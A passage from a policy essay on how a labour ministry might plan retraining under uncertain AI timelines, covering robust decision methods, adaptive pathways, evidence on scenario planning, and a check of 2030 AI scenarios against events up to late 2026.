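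Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. Fixed policies, from staying on the present course to a crash programme, each did badly in some futures or by some standards. The plan that held up set ten-year environmental milestones, adjusted policy every year to reach them, and included a "safety valve" that relaxed the effort if it became too expensive. Colleagues who stood in for interested parties then invented surprises, and the team tested the plan against those too.

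The method depends on how varied the computer's futures are. Lempert and colleagues consider it safer to include a few impossible futures than to leave out one that matters. If redundant accountants found other work after a course in every future the ministry modelled, a million runs would not reveal that retraining might be useless. Korinek, Jones and colleagues' economic model could supply some of the futures, since it already varies how much cognitive work AI takes over. The ministry would need to add assumptions about politics, law and the possibility that AI progress stalls.

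In AI policy, the idea of robustness seems to have spread further than the computation behind it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the method, along with a 2025 study that used it to evaluate British state support for nuclear power. Convergence Analysis reviews two earlier exercises that show how hard the full computation would be. Hua and Belfield studied whether the EU could enforce its competition law under different kinds of AI development. Their five factors gave 486 combinations, too many to assess by hand, so they mostly examined one factor at a time. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations, which they reduced to four scenarios by grouping experts' forecasts.

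Both shortcuts have drawbacks. Examining one factor at a time can hide combinations that matter. For example, early AGI with slow adoption requires a very different training programme from early AGI with fast adoption. Scenarios drawn from experts' forecasts will probably miss the futures that the experts have not thought of, and those are the futures a plan most needs to be robust to.

### Deciding in advance when to change course

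A ministry without a model can use assumption-based planning, a simpler method that James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army. Planners start with an existing plan, identify the assumptions it depends on, and ask which of these could fail during the life of the plan. For each vulnerable assumption they choose signposts that would warn of its failure, shaping actions that make failure less likely, and hedging actions that limit the damage.

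The three-year accountancy course, for example, assumes that accounts will still need a human signature in 2030. The signpost might be the first time an insurer covers accounts that no human has checked. As a shaping action, the ministry could ask for liability rules that keep a qualified person responsible. As a hedge, it could make the first year count towards other qualifications too, so that students could switch.

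The method doesn't require a forecast of AGI. Its main weakness is that planners may not notice their deepest assumptions. For example, the ministry's own target is based on the assumption that there will be jobs to retrain for.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues added timing in 2013 with dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method they developed for managing water in the Netherlands. Every policy works only up to a certain point. A dyke is adequate until the river rises above it, which may happen in 2040 in one scenario and 2080 in another. Planners find this point for each policy, work out which policies could take over, and draw the options like an underground railway map, with stations where they can switch policies. They then choose a first step that keeps good later options open, and decide what evidence would lead them to switch.

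The number of people who lose their jobs to AI each year is what matters for the ministry's planning. In the earlier backcast, 60,000 places could train 120,000 people a year, and new teachers needed two years of training. The ministry therefore has to start training more teachers two years before annual job losses pass 120,000. If losses are doubling every year, it has to start when they reach 30,000. If they are quadrupling, it has to start when they reach 7,500, and officials might not be able to distinguish those losses from ordinary redundancies.

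Staged action could fail this way in the loss table. River levels rise slowly enough for engineers to respond, but with AI the ministry might have less than two years between the first clear sign and the need for new teachers. The ministry could shorten its response time by training extra teachers now and employing them in ordinary schools until it needs them. This would cost money in every future, but it would make the later stages possible.

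### Which policies depend on the date?

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on a timeline. Some are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. These include building governments' technical expertise and their ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking progress, and maintaining forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict safety requirements for the near future assume early arrival, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes late arrival. The report recommends that governments state such assumptions openly and review them as evidence comes in.

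It then matches policies to the stage of AI development that should prompt them.

| Policy area | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
| Research, infrastructure and skills | Nothing, because support should be continuous | Stopping and starting is costly, and programmes take years to mature |
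| Jobs and education | Observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Officials can measure these and adjust their response |

The report also treats deployment as a separate stage, but gives it no policy area of its own. Rules on who is liable for accounts prepared by AI would be an obvious candidate. They would be unnecessary while the AI was still confined to a laboratory, but too late once thousands of firms had adopted it.

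On jobs, Sarma and colleagues warn against waiting, which the last row might seem to allow the ministry to do. Unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years to legislate and set up, so governments must build them before the layoffs, even if they do not use them until afterwards. The report adds that if AI suddenly automated a wide range of office work, retraining might not help, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. The ministry would then need income support more than colleges.

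The advice on research is less clearly independent of timelines. Sarma and colleagues want the United States to support its AI industry continuously because this strengthens the country whenever AGI arrives. But someone who fears losing control of AI within three years would see faster American progress as part of the danger, and the AI 2040 plan calls for the opposite. Under Lempert and colleagues' definition, a robust policy should also do well by the standards of people with different values. Better evaluation of AI probably meets this requirement, but continuous support for AI research does not clearly do so.

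The RAND team also concedes that many of its recommended preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines were correct. It concludes that governments should start immediately and favour whatever they can do quickly. That advice is sensible, but some of the policies described as robust still depend on the earliest dates being wrong.

Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI to military planning. Defence planners choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, and develop responses without waiting for everyone to agree on the probability of a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001. Sarma and colleagues say that planning for demanding cases often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. They want governments to treat early AGI in the same way and ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when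 AGI will arrive.

The comparison is a good argument for writing plans, which cost little, but a weaker one for buying capacity. Armed forces can assign existing ships and soldiers to a new contingency, whereas the ministry would need teachers who have not yet been trained. Defence departments also have to consider probabilities when they decide how many ships to build. A plausible scenario is enough to justify drafting an emergency income scheme, but justifying 67,000 permanent retraining places requires some judgement of how likely the layoffs are.

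### Is it safer to prepare too much?

Many people who want governments to plan for early AGI argue that preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues write that if transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s, unprepared governments could face dangerous systems without safeguards, failures in critical services and chaotic regulation. They add that if it arrived in 2050 instead, governments that had prepared would have trained experts and built ways to test and monitor AI earlier than necessary, but could still use both.

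The opposing argument is that preparation can also do harm that is easy to overlook. Money set aside for a speculative emergency can't be spent on present problems, such as the ministry's shortage of nurses. Premature regulation can favour large companies that are able to comply, discourage open-source developers and prevent people from using AI for defence. Nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented. The RAND report points out that such harms are spread out and delayed, whereas a disaster is vivid and people can trace it to a failure to prepare.

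The report also warns that people can use the argument to justify almost any spending, because they can defend each additional safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe. However large the possible harm, a measure is justified only if it would prevent enough of that harm for its cost. Suppose sudden mass layoffs would do £1 billion of harm. An emergency plan that costs £2 million and would prevent £100 million of that harm is worthwhile if the chance of such layoffs is above 2%. A second measure against the same layoffs that costs £80 million and would prevent another £100 million is worthwhile only if the chance is above 80%.

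This reply is less effective when the harm is extinction. Wiblin reports Ord's calculation that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths. A measure that reduced the risk very slightly could therefore be worth a great deal of money. But large stakes also make mistakes more serious, so a measure that might increase the risk needs better support than the claim that the risk is enormous. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, for example, but accepts that it could provoke a backlash or leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it was lifted.

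Underreacting to AI progress may be a more common error than overreacting. *The practical value of flawed models*, written in reply to titotal, accepts that plans should allow for extreme uncertainty but objects that critics concentrate on the few people who react too strongly, when the vast majority do virtually nothing, including many who could act. It argues that extreme uncertainty has to include a real chance of AGI within our lifetimes. That chance is enough to rule out doing nothing, though not enough to justify closing a college in 2027.

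It is safer to prepare too much than too little when the measures are cheap, reversible or useful in any case, such as break clauses, extra teachers, better employment data and a draft law on income support. This does not apply to closing the accountancy course, which would be a serious loss in most of the futures the advisers describe. The ministry therefore has good reason to act in stages and to pay for the preparations that would let it expand quickly.

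That choice is still risky. If layoffs quadrupled every year from 2027, even the extra teachers would be too few, and people would wait far longer than six months for a place. Lempert and colleagues would have officials record this risk alongside the decision to sign the leases. The finance ministry would then know that, if this happened, it would have to support people's incomes until the colleges could take them.

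## Do scenario methods improve judgement, and how have AI scenarios held up?

Many organisations, like the labour ministry, compare their plans across several futures, but researchers have rarely tested whether this improves their judgement. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the research and found only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement, and all three used students as participants.

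### Experiments on bias and confidence

One of the three concerned framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, an official might approve a course after reading that 60% of its students find work, but reject it after reading that 40% do not. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just finished a careful exercise may feel that they decided well whether or not they did.

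The other two experiments had opposite results for confidence. Paul Schoemaker's business students gave wider ranges after working through scenarios. In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate. Only the second experiment had a control group.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* tested scenarios in a business game that players could win only by changing strategy. Scenario analysis helped players switch by making them believe in a new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing. The researchers designed the game to reward switching, but the ministry can't be sure that closing its accountancy course is the right move.

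In *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design*, engineers and students weighed the environmental and financial merits of a new technology, with and without scenarios. Scenarios slightly improved six of the seven decision-making practices measured. The researchers used a questionnaire about how people made the decision, so they could not tell whether the decision turned out well.

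### What scenarios did to experts' judgement

Phadnis and colleagues tested the method on people with relevant experience. They ran one-day workshops at three American transport agencies, which had invited company owners, transport executives and government planners to advise on investments for the next 30 years. In all three workshops, the experts judged the investments before seeing any scenario and again after hearing how every group had judged them in its own scenario. In the first two, they also judged them in between, after studying one scenario in a group.

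| Host | What the experts judged | Before and after the whole workshop |
|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 16 investments | 55% of 343 judgements changed, with no clear change in overall confidence |
| Ocean port | 15 investments | 69% of 285 judgements changed, and average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| Federal transport agency | How to fund 13 types of infrastructure | Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% of 351 answers |

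Many individual judgements changed, but the experts as a whole became neither more nor less confident. The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. Some experts would probably have given different answers a few days later anyway, especially on the port's seven-point confidence scale. Others may have changed their minds because they spent a day talking to colleagues.

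The direction of the changes is better evidence that the scenarios had an effect. At the port, 47% of the judgements that changed after a single scenario became more favourable to the investment, but the figure was 63% for investments that the group had found useful in its scenario. Similarly, 69% of changed judgements became less favourable for investments that the group had found wasteful, compared with 53% overall. Part of the effect may be circular, because the same experts voted on whether an investment was useful and then filled in the questionnaire.

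Experts who began with the highest level of confidence changed about 36% of their judgements after one scenario, while the rest changed 73% in the first workshop and 76% in the second. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that people may discount a scenario that contradicts a firm belief. Another possible explanation is that some experts were already certain of a view the scenario supported, so they could not become more confident in it. If the first explanation is right, a workshop is least likely to influence the officials who most need it, such as one who is sure that AGI by 2029 is absurd.

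The result on flexibility is the most relevant to the ministry, which is considering break clauses in its leases. But the 351 answers came from only 27 people, who gave 13 each, and the statistical test treated every answer as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The workshop also included a discussion of which investments were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. That discussion may have taught people to prefer flexible options even if the scenarios had little effect. Half the answers still favoured the least flexible option, perhaps because the experts thought American roads and railways needed money urgently in any future.

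None of this shows that the new judgements were better. The investments had a 30-year horizon, so their results will not be known for decades. The experts also used the scenarios only once and were not accountable for their advice, whereas managers at a company like Shell use scenarios continually and face the consequences of their decisions.

People's state of mind can also affect the scenarios they write. Crawford reports laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates read real but one-sided information about the business world before developing scenarios. This reading dramatically altered how they saw the future. A ministry might therefore write different scenarios at a workshop held in the week of a famous AI proof than at one held in the week of a stock market crash.

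### Do companies that use foresight do better?

Studies of companies measure results instead of opinions, but cause and effect are hard to separate in them. A 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning to faster growth, higher profitability and a higher return on capital. Phadnis and colleagues object that successful firms may be more likely to use scenario planning, perhaps because they can afford to.

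René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum dealt with part of this problem in 2018 by comparing how well firms were prepared for the future in 2008 with their performance in 2015. The better-prepared firms later had higher profits and faster growth in market value. Because the researchers measured preparation first, later success cannot explain it. But good management in 2008 may explain both the preparation and the later performance. The study also covered foresight in general, and scenario planning is only one part of that.

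This research gives the ministry some reason to expect that scenarios will make its officials reconsider their plans and perhaps choose more flexible ones, but much less reason to expect that scenarios will make their beliefs about AI more accurate.

### The slowest scenarios compared with 2026

The AI scenarios can be partly checked against events. The best place to start is the lowest level of capability in each set, because AI can exceed the minimum given for 2030 well before then. The table lists five statements from the OECD's stall scenario and the bottom of the UK's 2026 scales.

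| Statement about 2030 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OECD: AI can complete software tasks of up to 4 hours | Overtaken |
| OECD: AI can do some university-level mathematics | Overtaken |
| UK: AI supports discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself | Overtaken in mathematics |
| UK: AI struggles with longer, open-ended tasks and is not fully reliable | Still true, but AI is improving quickly |
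| UK: people use AI mainly for certain tasks and in certain sectors | Still true |

The stall scenario's four-hour limit was already out of date when it appeared in February 2026. By that month, according to the Government Office for Science, AI could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. All four of the OECD's paths start from about two hours in 2025, and even the fastest would have reached only about four hours by February 2026. A lead of a few months over these paths is weak evidence about 2030, but it suggests that the OECD's range was too low in the short run.

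AI may soon outpace the next scenario up, in which progress slows and AI completes two-day software tasks by mid-2030. The OECD team's figures fit together only if a day means 24 hours of work, so two days is 48 hours, or two doublings from 12 hours. If task lengths double every seven months, AI will reach 48 hours in April 2027, about three years early. Recent growth has been faster than that. The Government Office for Science puts the length at about 4 minutes in March 2024, so it grew 180-fold in 23 months, doubling roughly every three months. The office warns that these tasks are tidier than most work and that the measure requires success only half the time, which is a low standard.

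The clearest case of AI passing a limit is in mathematics. The UK minimum dates from 15 June 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

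That case alone might not show that AI can make a breakthrough by itself, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But in October OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 other problems. Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so people had little chance to guide it.

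A defender of the UK minimum could reply that a computer can check a proof, whereas a new drug needs laboratory work and clinical trials. The Government Office for Science allows AI to outperform experts in checkable fields even in its slowest scenarios, but its examples are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. Mathematics is added only in the middle group of scenarios. The minimum may still hold for laboratory science, but it needs rewording.

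The slow scenarios have held up better on AI reliability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

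Even here AI is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% thirteen months later. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 test of precisely specified office tasks in which experts rated AI's work as good as or better than people's 47.6% of the time. In 2025 AI was close to human level on precisely specified tasks but rarely completed whole projects to a professional standard. A year later, much of that gap had closed.

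Adoption fits the slow scenarios best. In June, the Government Office for Science reported that about a quarter of British firms used AI, and that fewer than a third of those firms' employees did. If all firms were the same size, fewer than one worker in twelve would use AI, though large firms use it more. American figures from late 2026 are similar. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that a quarter of businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. According to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 16% of employees use it daily.

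This is close to Slow Burn, in which well-resourced digital firms account for most adoption and AI spreads about as fast as electrification did. But adoption has more than three years left to grow before 2030, so it may not stay near the minimum.

Job losses are small overall in Slow Burn, the mildest scenario of the set, but accountancy is among the hardest-hit sectors, along with software engineering and customer service. The three-year accountancy course is therefore at some risk even in this scenario.

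### When does a set of scenarios fail?

Scenario writers know that most scenarios in any set will not happen, so one is not wrong just because it does not happen. A set fails if events go beyond the range it covers, because officials who prepared for every scenario would still be unprepared.

By this standard, neither set of scenarios has failed. AI has moved past parts of the slowest scenarios, but the faster ones still cover what it can do. The OECD's stall scenario had progress stopping soon after 2025, so ruling it out this early mostly shows that progress did not stop then. Progress could still stop in 2027, at a much higher level of capability.

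The comparison can test some limits earlier than others. If AI passes a minimum for capability in 2026, for example by proving a theorem, it will still have passed it in 2030. Adoption can fall back below a minimum because firms can abandon tools that disappoint them. A maximum can't be tested properly until 2030, since AI that hasn't reached it yet still could. Scenarios that were too slow are therefore easier to identify than scenarios that were too fast, and readers should allow for this before concluding that fast scenarios are more accurate.

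A set of scenarios can also avoid failure by covering almost every outcome, as the OECD's four rates of progress do, but that does little to help an official choose the length of a lease. A wide range is useful only if the ministry would act differently at each end.

### What the UK's two sets imply for revision

In 2023, the Government Office for Science set a much lower minimum for 2030, in which AI only responds to requests, under human oversight. In the matching scenario, "AI Disappoints", an "AI bust" in 2025 causes a brief financial crisis and sends investors towards fusion energy and quantum computing. By 2030, AI still struggles with multi-step tasks.

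The opposite happened. Outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025, and by June 2026 the Government Office for Science described AI systems as already working with high autonomy. The new set of scenarios raised the minimum and moved the market correction to 2028. It described outcomes instead of tracking individual models so that it would last longer, but AI passed one of those outcomes within three months.

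Publication delays made the problem worse. The first report is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025, when its turning points for that year were already due. The OECD team stopped collecting evidence four months before it published.

The 2023 report was more accurate about what it treated as fairly certain. It predicted that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, leading models would keep improving, and freely available models would not overtake them for long. All three predictions held. They were safe, but they are useful to a ministry deciding how many software suppliers it can rely on.

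The errors were mostly at the bottom of one scale, so it would be better to redefine the slowest scenario than to widen every range. It could assume that AI progress halts at whatever level it has reached when officials use the scenario. Only the capability figures would then need updating. The story of what happens to firms and workers could stay the same, and departments that had built their own work on the scenarios would not have to start again.

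Those figures need frequent revision. If task lengths double every seven months, they more than triple in a year. At that rate, they would double four times in the 29 months between the date on the first UK report and the publication of the second. Adoption changes more slowly, so a yearly check is probably enough. It would also make sense to revise whenever a measurement crosses the edge of a range, even between scheduled reviews. A new set of scenarios every few months would be excessive, since officials need time to use the one they have.

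In its planning, the ministry should stop treating Slow Burn as the cautious case for what AI can do, but it can still use the scenario's account of slow adoption. Combining that account with much more capable AI gives the slow-adoption scenario that the ministry already had to write itself.

### Have governments used the scenarios?

The best-documented case is the UK's Department of Health and Social Care, which used the scenarios to test its current strategies and look for actions that would work in several futures, according to a case study in the Government Office for Science report. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, and asked how well the health and care system could deploy, govern and benefit from it. The department therefore left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and pushed the other three scenarios further into the future to make them more demanding. It then interviewed clinicians,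 regulators and AI specialists to check whether the results were credible.

The department's assumption kept it from planning for AI weaker than today's. The department also treated adoption as an open question, which matches the evidence so far. The case study describes how officials adapted the scenarios, but it doesn't name any policy, budget or contract that they changed as a result.

Other evidence of use is weaker. The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios to test policies and that demand for them is regular, but it is describing its own product and doesn't give a count of decisions. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the 2026 set. Hobbs and colleagues thank the delegations of nine countries for their comments on the OECD paper. Taking part in writing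 scenarios shows interest, but doesn't show that the scenarios changed any decisions.

Thirty-two members of the public gave their views on the first UK set of scenarios in workshops in three places. They preferred "AI Disappoints" because it frightened them least and seemed to leave society and jobs intact. The Government Office for Science concluded that policymakers should know how highly people value safety. Events have since ruled out this scenario more clearly than the others, so officials who want to respect the participants' wishes will have to look for ways to provide safety and secure jobs in a world with more capable AI.

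The labour ministry could test, at little cost, whether scenarios help its own officials. It could randomly assign 30 officials to a scenario workshop and 30 to an ordinary briefing of the same length, and ask everyone before and afterwards whether to sign the college leases. With groups this small, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance, but the ministry would have the control group that the transport agencies lacked. Both groups could also make short-range forecasts, such as how many accountants will be in work at the end of 2028. Once the outcomes were known, the ministry could see whether the workshop had made its officials more accurate or had only changed their minds.
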